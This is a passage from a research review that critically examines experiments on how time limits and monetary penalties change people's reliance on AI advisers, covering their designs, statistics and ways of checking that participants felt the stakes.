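| Baseline | 52% | 55% |
| Penalty | 54% | 55% |
| Time limit | 51% | 52% |

The difference of three percentage points between the baseline and the time limit is about a quarter of a review per participant. Advice added three points to accuracy at baseline and one point under either pressure. These figures need some caution because Haduong and Smith's table repeats them exactly for all three explanation groups, even though their tests found clear differences in accuracy between the groups. They probably copied one set of numbers into every row. They also write that the penalty reduced overall accuracy, which the figures do not support.

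The clearest effects were on how long participants took. With the penalty, they took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice. With the 30-second limit, they took about 20 seconds on average, so most hurried more than they needed to, like the puzzle solvers in the experiment by Buser and colleagues. Haduong and Smith compare this to choking under pressure and suggest that anxiety about the limit hurt performance.

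The extra time people took under the penalty hardly helped them. They may have been looking for clues that were not there. When asked how they had judged the reviews, 24 participants mentioned grammar, typing errors or punctuation, and 23 mentioned how specific the review was. Several admitted to guessing.

Contrary to Haduong and Smith's expectations, participants who trusted the AI adviser more switched to its answers less often, whether it was right or wrong (lower RAIR and higher RSR). They rated their trust after the task, so people whose first answers had matched the AI's may have come to trust it. Ten participants wrote that they started to rely on the AI when its first few answers agreed with theirs. The trust scale may also have been reversed in the analysis. Either way, a higher trust rating in this experiment cannot be used as a measure of greater reliance.

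The two measures of risk aversion caused a similar difficulty. Participants who were risk-loving according to a personality questionnaire were risk-averse according to a set of gambles, and vice versa. Yet in the model, higher scores on both measures were associated with lower RAIR. Neither measure predicted RSR or accuracy, so the results are of little use for predicting which participants pressure will affect.

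### Whether the time limit increased reliance

Haduong and Smith write that the time limit stressed participants and led them to rely more on the AI, which lowered RAIR, RSR and accuracy. The fall in RSR fits this account, because people gave up more of their own right answers to follow wrong advice. But the fall in RAIR counts against it, because people who relied more on the AI would also have accepted more of its right answers, which should have raised RAIR.

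How the two changes combine depends on their sizes. If *w* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, then

switching rate = *w* × RAIR + (1 − *w*) × (1 − RSR).

When the AI is right in half of the disagreements, reliance rises only if RSR falls by more percentage points than RAIR does. The following figures are invented, and in each of the three cases with a time limit both ratios fall:

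| | RAIR | RSR | Switching rate | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 40% | 70% | 35% | 55% |
| Time limit, mostly RSR falls | 35% | 55% | 40% | 45% |
| Time limit, equal falls | 30% | 60% | 35% | 45% |
| Time limit, mostly RAIR falls | 25% | 65% | 30% | 45% |

Participants use the advice equally badly in all three cases with a time limit, but they follow the AI more often in one, equally often in another and less often in the third. When RAIR and RSR both fall, people have become worse at telling good advice from bad. A researcher needs the switching rate in each condition to find out whether they also followed the AI more often.

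The results for the group without explanations come closest to supporting Haduong and Smith's account. This group's RSR fell under the time limit while its RAIR hardly changed, so its members probably switched somewhat more often. But their RSR also fell under the penalty, with little change in RAIR, so by the same reasoning the penalty increased their reliance too, although it made people slower and, as Haduong and Smith suspect, more sceptical. None of these changes was statistically significant in the direct comparisons.

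The direct support for greater reliance under the time limit comes from participants' comments. One wrote that they ended up going along with the AI's decision in the timed cases but looked for typing errors and missing punctuation in the others. Two said they relied on the AI heavily or entirely under the limit. The comments plausibly describe what some participants did. The survey asked only how participants had judged the reviews, so others may have done the same without mentioning it.

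However, the comments cannot describe most participants. Someone who simply adopts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. If many people had started doing this under the time limit, average RAIR would have risen. It fell in two groups and barely moved in the third, so for everyone who gave in to the AI, others must have kept a wrong first answer, which hurried people can do without reading the advice.

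### An experiment that did combine the pressures

In a paper for a course at the University of British Columbia, Jinks and Volosiuk tested whether people would trust an AI adviser more if it appeared as a talking human figure on video than if it gave the same advice in text. They compared the two in a high-stakes setting, which they created with time limits and money.

Their 24 participants, whom they recruited through personal contacts, played mortgage brokers. For each client, the participant read a financial profile and decided whether to take the client on or decline, depending on whether the bank seemed likely to approve the mortgage. The experiment had three phases:

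1. In eight cases, participants decided without AI, with up to 60 seconds for each case.
2. In another eight, they received advice from the text adviser four times and the video adviser four times, with tighter limits.
3. In the last nine, they chose one of the two advisers for each case, with tight limits and larger sums at stake.

The AI was right about 80% of the time, and its errors came at fixed points. Commissions and penalties were percentages of the mortgage:

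| Participant | Bank approves | Bank rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the client | +1% | −0.6% |
| Declines the client | −0.4% | 0 |
| Runs out of time | −0.6% | −0.6% |

This scheme includes penalties, but it isn't a loss-framed bonus of the kind used in Haduong and Smith's 2024 experiments, because participants did not start with a sum that shrank with each error. Jinks and Volosiuk do not mention paying the commissions in cash. They let participants compare results on an anonymous leaderboard at the end, so some of the pressure may have come from wanting to do well in front of others, including the researchers they knew.

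The payoffs also encourage participants to take clients on. If *p* is the chance that the bank approves, taking the client earns an average of *p* − 0.6(1 − *p*) percent of the mortgage, and declining costs an average of 0.4*p* percent. Taking the client is therefore better whenever *p* exceeds 30%. If the bank approves 65% of all clients and the AI is right 80% of the time for both good and bad ones, a client whom the AI advises against still has about a 32% chance of approval, so a participant who wants to earn as much as possible should overrule the AI. In an experiment with payoffs like these, a low rate of following the AI might mean that participants are trying to maximize their earnings, not that they distrust the AI.

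Jinks and Volosiuk set the time limits using median times from earlier phases, adapted to each participant's own pace. Participants must have sped up to meet these limits, because Jinks and Volosiuk counted only 13 time-outs, or 6% if all were among the last phase's 216 decisions. The penalty for a time-out gave participants good reason to hurry. Any answer was at least as good as none, and a participant who declined a client at the last second could lose no more than 0.4%.

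In a survey at the end, participants rated how far they agreed that they had felt pressure to make the right decision, and the average was 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. Jinks and Volosiuk found this significantly higher than the midpoint of 4 (p < 0.0001) and concluded that the design had created a high-stakes environment. Participants did report some pressure, but the midpoint is only a label on the scale, and people might give a similar answer after any test that shows them their score. A comparison group without the tight time limits and larger sums would have shown how much of the 5.25 came from the method.

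The same gap rules out any conclusion about reliance, because all participants went through the same phases in the same order and none received AI advice under low stakes throughout. Comparing how often they agreed with the AI in the second and third phases would not isolate the method's effect. By the third phase, they had also had more practice, learned from the AI's mistakes and begun to choose their adviser, and the cases were different. Jinks and Volosiuk acknowledge that the fixed order may have linked the difficulty of the cases to where the AI made errors.

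The experiment also did not measure switching. Participants saw the recommendation before they gave any answer, so Jinks and Volosiuk could record only how often the final decision matched it. Participants agreed more often with the video adviser than with the text adviser, but they chose the adviser themselves, so the difference may reflect who preferred video or when they used it.

The experiment found little difference in its main comparison, between the text and video advisers. Average trust was 4.52 for the text adviser and 4.64 for the video adviser (p = 0.80). After one of the AI's errors, 5 of 14 text users and 2 of 12 video users switched to the other adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least one of those numbers is wrong, because they add up to 26 people and the study had 24. Jinks and Volosiuk called their study an exploratory pilot. It shows that one experiment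 can combine the two pressures without many time-outs, which is useful for planning a larger one.

The researchers calculated the stakes as the potential commission divided by the time allowed. Halving the time therefore doubles the calculated stakes, even though the participant could gain or lose the same amount. This measure cannot separate the effect of having more to lose from the effect of having less time.

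### From proposal to finding

Jinks and Volosiuk make the claim twice, in their introduction and in their review of earlier work. The version of Haduong and Smith's paper available to them in December 2024 contained something close to each part of it. Haduong and Smith used a loss-framed bonus, which Jinks and Volosiuk describe correctly, and participants on that bonus changed more answers in one of two experiments. Haduong and Smith also mentioned time pressure in their proposal for future research.

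The most likely explanation is that Jinks and Volosiuk confused the paper's proposal with its results when they summarised it. This is an easy mistake for readers who intend to run the proposed experiment themselves. It did little harm to their own study, because comparing a video adviser with a text adviser does not require that pressure increases reliance. But others could cite the sentence as evidence, along with Jinks and Volosiuk's conclusion that a high-stakes environment "can be reliably induced". The method would then seem to have support from two independent studies.

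Haduong and Smith's revision has made the mistake harder to notice. The paper now describes an experiment with both a monetary penalty and a time limit, and reports that the time limit led people to rely more on the AI. The abstract mentions the financial incentives and time limits in one sentence, and Haduong likewise introduces the experiment as one in which people made decisions "under performance and time pressure". Only the description of the procedure shows that nobody faced the penalty and the limit together.

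The 2025 experiment appears to have been published only in the preprint and the dissertation, and the course paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. Anyone who cites Haduong and Smith for this method should say which version they mean, because the two report different experiments.

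## Other experiments on AI advice under time limits or monetary penalties

Other researchers have studied time limits and money separately. Some found that people follow AI advice more when they have to hurry, mainly when the advice is on the screen from the start. Money had less consistent effects. In two large experiments it made people ask for advice less often, but in a smaller one it may have made them accept more wrong advice.

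### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. The participants judged the same 20 images twice, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

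To measure reliance, the researchers used a variant of the weight of advice:

|final − first| / (|final − AI's| + |final − first|)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.11, so the effect could be negligible, fairly large, or in between.

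The formula doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. Someone who first says 40%, sees 60% from the AI and then says 30% still scores 0.25. Even without advice, people would give somewhat different answers after two weeks, and the formula counts those changes as reliance.

Rosbach and colleagues therefore also fitted regressions that predict the final estimate from the person's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had a coefficient of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. But haste could raise this coefficient without changing anyone's attitude to the AI. The countdown seems to have applied to the same images in both rounds, so people also made their first estimates of those images in a hurry. Those estimates missed the true value by 15.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.6 for the other images. A hasty first estimate is a poorer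 guide to what a pathologist thinks of an image, so its coefficient in the regression will be smaller and the AI's will be larger.

The researchers also counted how often participants switched from a right judgment to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. They treated an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. Participants switched this way in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7% each). The denominators include cases in which the AI was right, so these rates can't be converted into RSR.

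In those cases, participants' final estimates were further from the truth under the countdown (27.8 points on average, against 19.4). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the harm from wrong advice more severe. They did not test this, and with only 19 widely scattered cases on each side, the difference could easily be due to chance (a simple test gives p of about 0.19).

Relying more on the AI did no visible harm overall. With the AI's help, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The AI reduced the average error by about two points without the countdown and about three with it, but the difference between those reductions wasn't statistically significant.

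### Alien patients and a soft deadline

Swaroop and colleagues asked members of the public to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of logical rules for choosing a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. One group saw the recommendation immediately, and another saw it only after giving an answer. A third group received no advice, and a fourth received a random mixture of all three arrangements.

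Under time pressure, a timer counted down from 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero. Participants could still answer after that with no monetary penalty. Those who saw the advice after answering had another 20 seconds on the timer to reconsider. The only performance pay was a $3 prize for the best participant in each group.

The researchers ran the study twice. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. In the second, each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with the timer or without it. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best:

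| Experiment | Advice appeared | Without timer | With timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before the answer | 51% | 56% |
| First | After a first answer | 37% | 42% |
| Second | Before the answer | 41% | 59% |
| Second | After a first answer | 36% | 44% |

For advice shown before the answer, the increase was statistically significant in the second experiment (p = 0.008) but not in the first (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people in the first experiment who had already worked with the timer kept working quickly after it was removed, which would have hidden part of its effect. Participants in Haduong and Smith (2025) also went through both timed and untimed conditions, so the same carryover may have weakened the effects there.

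In the second experiment, the timer seems to have had a larger effect when the advice came first, with a rise of 18 points compared with 8 in the other arrangement. However, the published standard errors imply that this difference could be due to chance (p of about 0.24). The measure also counts people who reached the AI's answer independently, and it covers only bad advice, so it can't show whether hurried people also accepted more good advice.

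Relying on the AI may have been a sensible way to save time. When people saw the advice first, the timer cut their average time per alien from 76 to 41 seconds, and their accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%. Among people without AI advice, accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

People also differed a good deal in how often they followed bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves and called the half that followed it more often overreliers. Behaviour in the first ten minutes of the second experiment predicted which half a person would belong to in the last ten. With the timer running, overreliers who received the mixture of arrangements scored 55% on hard cases when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half scored about the same either way. This was an exploratory analysis of a small part of the sample. The researchers did not test whether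 the timer affected the two halves differently, so it is unclear whether time pressure makes careful people overrely on the AI or mainly affects those who already rely on it.

### Weaker and stronger advisers

*Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University (van Rossum, 2025), compared AI advice with human advice. Seventy-four participants judged patterns resembling QR codes, with enough time in some trials and under time pressure in others. Some received advice from an AI and others from a person, and the adviser was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

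Van Rossum fitted a drift-diffusion model and found that advice mainly moved the starting point of the decision, which supports the idea that advice acts as a head start. When people had enough time, they were biased against the less accurate AI's advice. Time pressure reduced this bias but did not make people rely more on the more accurate AI. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate.

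A time limit can therefore make people follow an AI more by weakening their resistance to it. This can be reasonable, because in a choice between two answers, advice that is right 60% of the time is better than a coin toss, and people who tend to go against it waste information. But the sample is small for such a detailed pattern, particularly because each participant had only one kind of adviser.

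### How much effort is worth

Money changes what an error costs, which should affect whether people think it worthwhile to work out an answer themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this with a simple model. A right answer earns a reward *γ*, a wrong one costs a penalty *β*, and working out the answer costs effort worth *λ*. If *P*(AI) and *P*(H) are the AI's and the person's chances of being right, accepting the advice is worth

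*P*(AI) × *γ* − (1 − *P*(AI)) × *β*,

and solving the problem independently is worth

*P*(H) × *γ* − (1 − *P*(H)) × *β* − *λ*.

A person who wants the larger amount will accept the advice whenever

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*).

The last term is how much worse than the person the AI can be before it pays to do the work. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence and the effort is worth 1 penny. Without a penalty, the person should accept advice from an AI up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are. The following figures show what happens if an error also costs 6 pence, or if a time limit doubles the cost of effort because every minute on one problem leaves less for the others:

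| | Effort worth 1 penny | Effort worth 2 pence |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 17 points | 33 points |
| 6-pence penalty | 8 points | 17 points |

The penalty and the time limit cancel each other here, as they can in the drift-diffusion model.

The model applies best to people who see the advice before they start. In the judge-adviser procedure, people have already worked out their own answer when they see the advice, so accepting it saves them only the effort of checking it. The model also assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are. Someone who overrates their own judgment will reject good advice regardless of the penalty.

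Holstein and colleagues then tested a different remedy, a bonus for solving problems independently. They showed 180 people 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion and its level of confidence. Participants could accept the suggestion or choose to classify the photograph themselves from a list of 16 categories. The experiment had three pay schemes and nobody lost money for errors:

| Pay scheme | Any right answer | Extra for solving it independently | Suggestions accepted | Final accuracy |
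|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 pence | None | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Static bonus | 3 pence | 3 pence | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Dynamic bonus | 3 pence | 6 pence, only when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's suggestion outright, but much of the drop came from people who chose to solve the problem and then entered the AI's answer, which still earned them the extra money. Several participants admitted doing this. Holstein and colleagues found matching answers at a rate of 45.4% under the static bonus and 17.3% under standard pay, though some people may have reached the same answer independently. Counting matching answers as accepted suggestions reduces the gap between those two groups from 37 percentage points to about 7 or 9, depending on whether the rates refer to all the photographs or only those that people chose to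 solve.

The percentages for accepted suggestions also need some care, because the overall figure under the dynamic bonus, 19.9%, is well below the average for the three categories of photographs. Acceptance in the categories, which had ten photographs each, was 32.4%, 52.3% and 13.1%, an average of about 33%. The researchers gave more weight to participants whose choices varied less, which probably favoured people who almost never accepted a suggestion.

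Both differences in accuracy are tiny, at about a tenth of a standard deviation, although the paper describes them as highly significant and presents the dynamic bonus as an improvement. With 60 people per group, a difference of that size would normally give a p-value of around 0.6. The reported test statistics are so large that the software may have treated the statistical weights as extra participants. The fall in accepted suggestions is large enough to be significant without such an error, but the differences in accuracy are not.

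Every participant had five minutes for the whole task, so the experiment can't show whether the bonuses would have worked differently without a time limit.

### Raised stakes in diagnosis

Johnson tested whether people use advice more carefully when they have more to lose. He randomly assigned 52 participants to low or raised stakes for the diagnosis of block creatures:

| | Low stakes (24 people) | Raised stakes (28 people) |
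|---|---|---|
| Bonus at risk | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Bonus shrinks below | 75% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
| Lower end of the reductions | 60% accuracy | 75% accuracy |
| Story about the disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment |

Everyone received £4.50 in the end. The groups differed in the size of the bonus, the required accuracy and the story, so the experiment can't show which of the three caused any effect.

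The AI was right on 70% of the test images, so the accuracy required under raised stakes gave people a good reason not to simply follow it. If the bonus fell linearly to zero, someone who always followed the AI would have kept two thirds of the bonus under low stakes and none under raised stakes. Participants could learn the AI's accuracy from the 20 practice images, which came with the right answers, because the AI was also right on 70% of those.

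The results nevertheless point slightly towards more reliance. The median RAIR was 0.67 under raised stakes and 0.61 under low stakes (p = 0.51), and the median RSR was 0.33 and 0.42 respectively (p = 0.054), but neither difference was statistically significant. Johnson did find a significant increase in what he calls overreliance, the share of cases with wrong advice in which the final diagnosis was also wrong. However, the increase was barely significant, and the measure also counts cases in which people had made the same mistake before they saw the advice.

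Johnson also reports that raising the stakes made people with AI support take 0.44 standard deviations longer to decide. He calls this difference significant, but with groups of 24 and 28 it would ordinarily give a p-value of about 0.12.

Under low stakes, people who took one standard deviation longer had about three times the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice (odds ratio 3.09). Under raised stakes, Johnson's model multiplies that ratio by 0.32, which gives almost exactly 1, so extra time no longer went with better resistance to wrong advice. The estimates don't support Johnson's summary, which describes people as increasingly deferring to wrong advice the longer they took. People also chose how long to take, perhaps spending more time on images they found confusing, so the model can't show whether the extra time itself helped.

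In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, Introzzi found that higher economic stakes, like Haduong and Smith's penalty, tended to make people slower without noticeably improving their accuracy. A more competent adviser improved people's use of advice more than higher stakes did.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Most studies of AI advice require an answer to every question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and chose an AI that nearly always got them wrong.

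In three of their experiments, participants either had no financial stake in their answers or gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, with 812 people, the experimenters explained the payments once. In Study 3, with 843 people, they repeated the explanation before every question. Participants in the groups with AI could ask for its answer to each question. In Study 4, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

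Money made people ask for advice less often. The average fell from 5.44 to 4.93 requests out of six in Study 2 (about 9%) and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3 (about 14%). Both reductions were modest but statistically significant.

The effects on accuracy are harder to follow in the paper, because a sentence about Study 4 attributes the improvement to people without AI advice. The detailed results show the opposite:

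| Study | Without AI: no money | Without AI: money | With AI: no money | With AI: money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.6% | 33.4% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 14.3% |

The percentages are shares of all six questions, including those that people declined to answer. Money raised the share of right answers in all three studies when AI advice was available, but only in Study 2 when it wasn't. People in Study 4 always saw the AI's answer, so the improvement there can't have come from requesting advice less often. They must have rejected more of the advice they saw.

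Putting money at stake helped people without AI avoid some errors by admitting that they didn't know, but counting declined questions as failures hides this benefit. In Study 3, they declined 41% of the questions when money was at stake and 32% when it wasn't. Of the questions they answered, they got about 45% right with money at stake and 41% without.

People with access to the AI seldom declined to answer. In Study 3, they declined 2% of questions when no money was at stake and 8% when it was. Because a right answer gained 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, answering paid only for someone with a better than even chance of being right. The average participant with both AI access and money at stake got 16% right and 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with no loss for declining them all.

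Marcoccia and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that money can make people rely less on an AI, but their setup was unusual because the advice was almost always wrong. Participants could do as well by rejecting all of it as by judging it carefully, so the experiments can't show whether people with money at stake would also have rejected good advice. The experiments also introduced the reward and the penalty together, so the penalty may not have caused the effect.

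The researchers mention related experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident. According to the researchers' summary, neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated this pattern.

### A trial with timed tasks and three penalties

In August 2026, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) of Clemson University registered an experiment titled *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. They plan to have 400 people each complete three sets of 30 time-limited counting tasks. Participants will start each set with $4.50, gain $0.25 for each right answer and lose $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375 for each wrong one, depending on their group.

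The AI's recommendation is right two thirds of the time. Participants can press one button to see it and another to enter it as their answer, so the researchers will be able to distinguish looking at advice from using it. Only one of the first two sets includes the AI. Before the third set, participants state the most they would pay for access to the AI, and they get access if a randomly drawn price is no higher than that amount.

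Following the AI always earns money on average, but less as the penalty rises. The value of a participant's own answers depends on how good they are at counting:

| Penalty | Following the AI | Own answers, right 80% of the time | Own answers, right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.125 | 12.5 cents per task | 17.5 cents | 6.3 cents |
| $0.25 | 8.3 cents | 15.0 cents | 0 cents |
| $0.375 | 4.2 cents | 12.5 cents | −6.3 cents |

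A larger penalty for wrong answers makes it more costly to rely on the less accurate source. Participants who count better than the AI therefore have more reason to ignore it, and those who count worse have more reason to follow it. If participants respond sensibly, average reliance could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how many are in each group.

The researchers predict that people will pay more for access to the AI when errors cost more, which follows if people think the AI makes them more accurate. Someone who expects it to give them five more right answers per hundred tasks should pay up to 56 cents to use it for a set of 30 tasks at the lowest penalty, and up to 94 cents at the highest.

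The starting balance is also large enough to keep the penalty meaningful. Even in the highest-penalty group, participants would use up the balance only if they answered fewer than about 36% of the tasks correctly.

The trial varies the penalty but gives everyone a time limit, so it cannot show how the two interact. Every group faces a penalty, and participants don't give a first answer before they can see the advice, so the researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR. Using pilot data, they calculate that they can detect a difference in accuracy of 1.9 percentage points between tasks with and without the AI. Testing whether the penalty changes that benefit requires comparing groups of about 133 people, and the same data imply that they could reliably detect only changes of about 4.7 points or more.

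The registry's last update, on 15 September 2026, listed the trial as ongoing and included no results. Data collection was due to end on 7 October.

### Why the results disagree

The table compares the direction of the effects. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant, which in a small study doesn't rule out a real effect.

| Study | Manipulation | Measure | Direction |
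|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Ten-second countdown | Weight on the AI's estimate | Up |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Ten-second countdown | Right judgments given up for wrong advice | Same frequency |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | Soft 60-second timer | Agreement with bad advice shown first | No clear change |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Soft 60-second timer | Agreement with bad advice shown first | Up |
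| van Rossum | Time pressure | Aversion to the less accurate AI | Down |
| van Rossum | Time pressure | Reliance on the more accurate AI | No increase |
| Haduong and Smith, 2025 | 30-second limit | RAIR and RSR | Down with written explanations, otherwise no clear change |
| Haduong and Smith, 2025 | Penalty for errors | RSR | Down with written explanations, otherwise no clear change |
| Johnson | Larger bonus at risk, stricter target, graver story | RAIR | No clear change |
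| Johnson | Larger bonus at risk, stricter target, graver story | RSR | Lower, but not quite significant |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Reward and penalty | Requests for AI advice | Down |
| Holstein and colleagues | Bonus for independent answers | Suggestions accepted outright | Down |

The effect of a time limit most plausibly depends on when the advice appears. Accepting advice is the quickest way to finish if it is on the screen from the start, but people who have already answered can finish faster by keeping their answer. The clearest increases in acceptance come from Rosbach and colleagues, who displayed the AI's estimate throughout the second round, and from the participants in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment who saw the advice first. Haduong and Smith asked for an answer before showing the advice, and their time limit did not lead people to accept more good advice.

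An experiment by Cao and colleagues, as summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, fits this explanation. Giving people less time before their first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it. A researcher could test the explanation directly by assigning people to see advice before or after answering, with enough participants to compare the time limit's effect between the two groups.

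The type of answer also matters, because a yes-or-no question can easily miss a small shift in reliance. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants gave the AI's advice more weight, but wrong advice did not overturn correct judgments more often. Suppose a pathologist's estimate is 40% and the AI's is 20%. With a weight of 0.48 on the AI's advice, the final estimate is 30.4%, and with a weight of 0.54 it is 29.2%. Both are above the 25% threshold, so the yes-or-no judgment stays the same even though reliance has risen.

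The studies of monetary stakes disagree partly because they rewarded different things. Holstein and colleagues paid people to answer independently, so it isn't surprising that fewer accepted the suggestion. Marcoccia and colleagues paid for accuracy when the AI was nearly useless and people could decline without penalty. Johnson's participants had to give a diagnosis, and the AI was right more than half the time. If higher stakes made them doubt themselves, following the AI was the obvious alternative. Johnson similarly suggests that people who can't verify their own judgment may defer to the AI under pressure, possibly to share responsibility for the decision.

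## Checking that participants felt the stakes, and whether results carry over to real ones

When a deduction or a time limit doesn't change how people use AI advice, the pressure may have had no effect, or participants may not have felt any. Experimenters can distinguish between these explanations with a manipulation check, which measures whether participants felt the intended pressure. A successful check doesn't show that the pressure resembled that of a real high-stakes decision, which is much harder to establish.

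### Measuring the pressure

The easiest check is to ask participants to rate how rushed they felt and how much the task mattered to them. These need separate ratings because people can hurry through a task without caring about it, or care about it without feeling hurried. Two suitable statements are "I had to rush" and "It mattered to me whether my answers were right". In a four-cell design, the time limit should mainly increase agreement with the first statement, and the deduction should mainly increase agreement with the second. If the time limit raises both ratings equally, participants may be reporting general discomfort.

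A high rating, like the one Jinks and Volosiuk reported, means little without a low-stakes group for comparison, even if the questionnaire is longer. Frank (2019), in *Hey Siri, Can I Trust You With My Life?*, measured perceived risk with ten questions in health, legal and retail settings, and the scale's reliability was at least 0.93 out of a possible 1. The ten answers agreed closely with one another, but this doesn't show how much risk participants felt compared with people in a safer situation. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the comparison needs about 140 people per group to detect a difference of half a point with 80% power.

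Participants may also report the pressure they think the experimenter expects. Someone who has just read about deductions beside a red countdown can guess why they are being asked how much pressure they felt. Adding a low-stakes group doesn't solve this, because its members read milder instructions and can guess that they should feel calm. An experimenter can estimate the size of this effect by showing both sets of instructions to people who don't do the task and asking them to predict each group's ratings. If they predict the difference that participants report, the ratings are little evidence that anyone felt pressure.

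If the question comes at the end, participants' ratings partly reflect how well they think they did, but asking it halfway through reminds them of the stakes. Asking a random half of the participants at each point would show whether the question changes behaviour.

Participants find it harder to adjust their behaviour to the experimenter's wishes than their self-reports. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered students in Nairobi either an ordinary bonus for a correct answer or one a hundred times larger. About two thirds of the students later recalled the exact amount, and those offered the larger bonus took 39% longer per question. The researchers take the extra time as a sign that the students believed the offer, since people who doubted it would have had no reason to work harder.

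A later experiment in Kenya by four of the same researchers and a new colleague weakens that inference. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) also raised the stakes a hundredfold, but some participants only imagined the money. The median decision time rose from 118 to 137 seconds with real money and from 115 to 136 seconds with imagined money. Longer response times therefore show that people noticed the larger amounts, but not that they expected to receive them.

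Response times are especially hard to interpret when an experiment combines a deduction with a time limit. The two have opposite effects on speed, which can cancel out even if people feel both pressures strongly. Experimenters should therefore check the deduction's effect by comparing pay schemes within the same time condition.

Physiological measures, such as heart rate, sweating and pupil size, don't depend on what participants want to report. But the body reacts in similar ways to fear of a loss, hope of a gain, mental effort and haste. A faster heartbeat under a time limit may mean only that someone is hurrying. The stress hormone cortisol peaks many minutes after the stress begins, so it can't show which of several short consecutive blocks caused the stress. These measures also require a resting measurement for each person and equipment that few online participants have.

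Researchers shouldn't exclude participants from the main analysis for failing any of these checks. Excluding them, like excluding people who time out, may leave groups that are no longer comparable between conditions. Enke and colleagues kept everyone, then found similar results when they separately analyzed the students who had recalled the bonus exactly.

### What the method leaves out

Real high-stakes decisions have several features that a short time limit and a loss-framed bonus reproduce poorly or not at all:

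| Feature of the real decision | Does the method reproduce it? | What would come closer |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is large relative to income | No, participants risk a few dollars | Sums worth weeks of income |
| Nobody can undo the outcome | Barely, since the deduction is final but easy to earn back | Little that is ethical |
| Someone else suffers | No, only the participant loses | Errors that reduce a donation |
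| The decision maker must answer for it | No, participants are usually anonymous | A justification to a named person |
| The decision maker has training | No | Professionals, or lay people trained to a fixed standard |
| The decision maker has seen many similar cases | Hardly, in half an hour | Sessions over several weeks with feedback |
| Time is short | Yes, if the real decision is urgent | A limit based on the real workplace |

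Participants in Haduong and Smith's 2024 study could lose at most $2.80 through errors, about a thousandth of a $3,000 monthly income. A surgeon or a homeowner without flood insurance can face losses they will never recover. People often respond to the prospect of such losses by postponing the decision or gathering more information, but most experiments on AI advice allow neither.

A bonus also makes the participant bear the loss, whereas when a doctor misreads a scan, the patient suffers most of the harm and the doctor's pay usually stays the same. An experimenter could instead promise a hospital charity $4.00 for each participant and deduct 50 cents for each error. This would give participants a reason to care about someone else, though a smaller donation is still much less serious than an injured patient.

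Accountability could increase or decrease reliance on advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, reason that people who must answer for a decision examine advice more critically and so give more weight to an adviser's known flaws. They expect this to reduce reliance on algorithms in particular, because people tend to punish an algorithm's errors more than a human's. Johnson suggests that people defer to the AI to share responsibility, which implies that accountability would increase reliance. A deduction that no other person sees can't settle this disagreement, because the participant doesn't have to answer to anyone for the decision.

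Being watched can affect performance by itself. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2005), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues gave 39 students at the University of Chicago one minute to solve each set of three anagrams and paid them 33 cents per anagram solved. The students solved an average of 1.16 per set in private and 0.67 when standing in front of the group. The money and time limit were the same in both conditions, so the audience, or the awkwardness of standing up to work, cut performance by about 40%. Online participants work without an audience, so they don't face this pressure.

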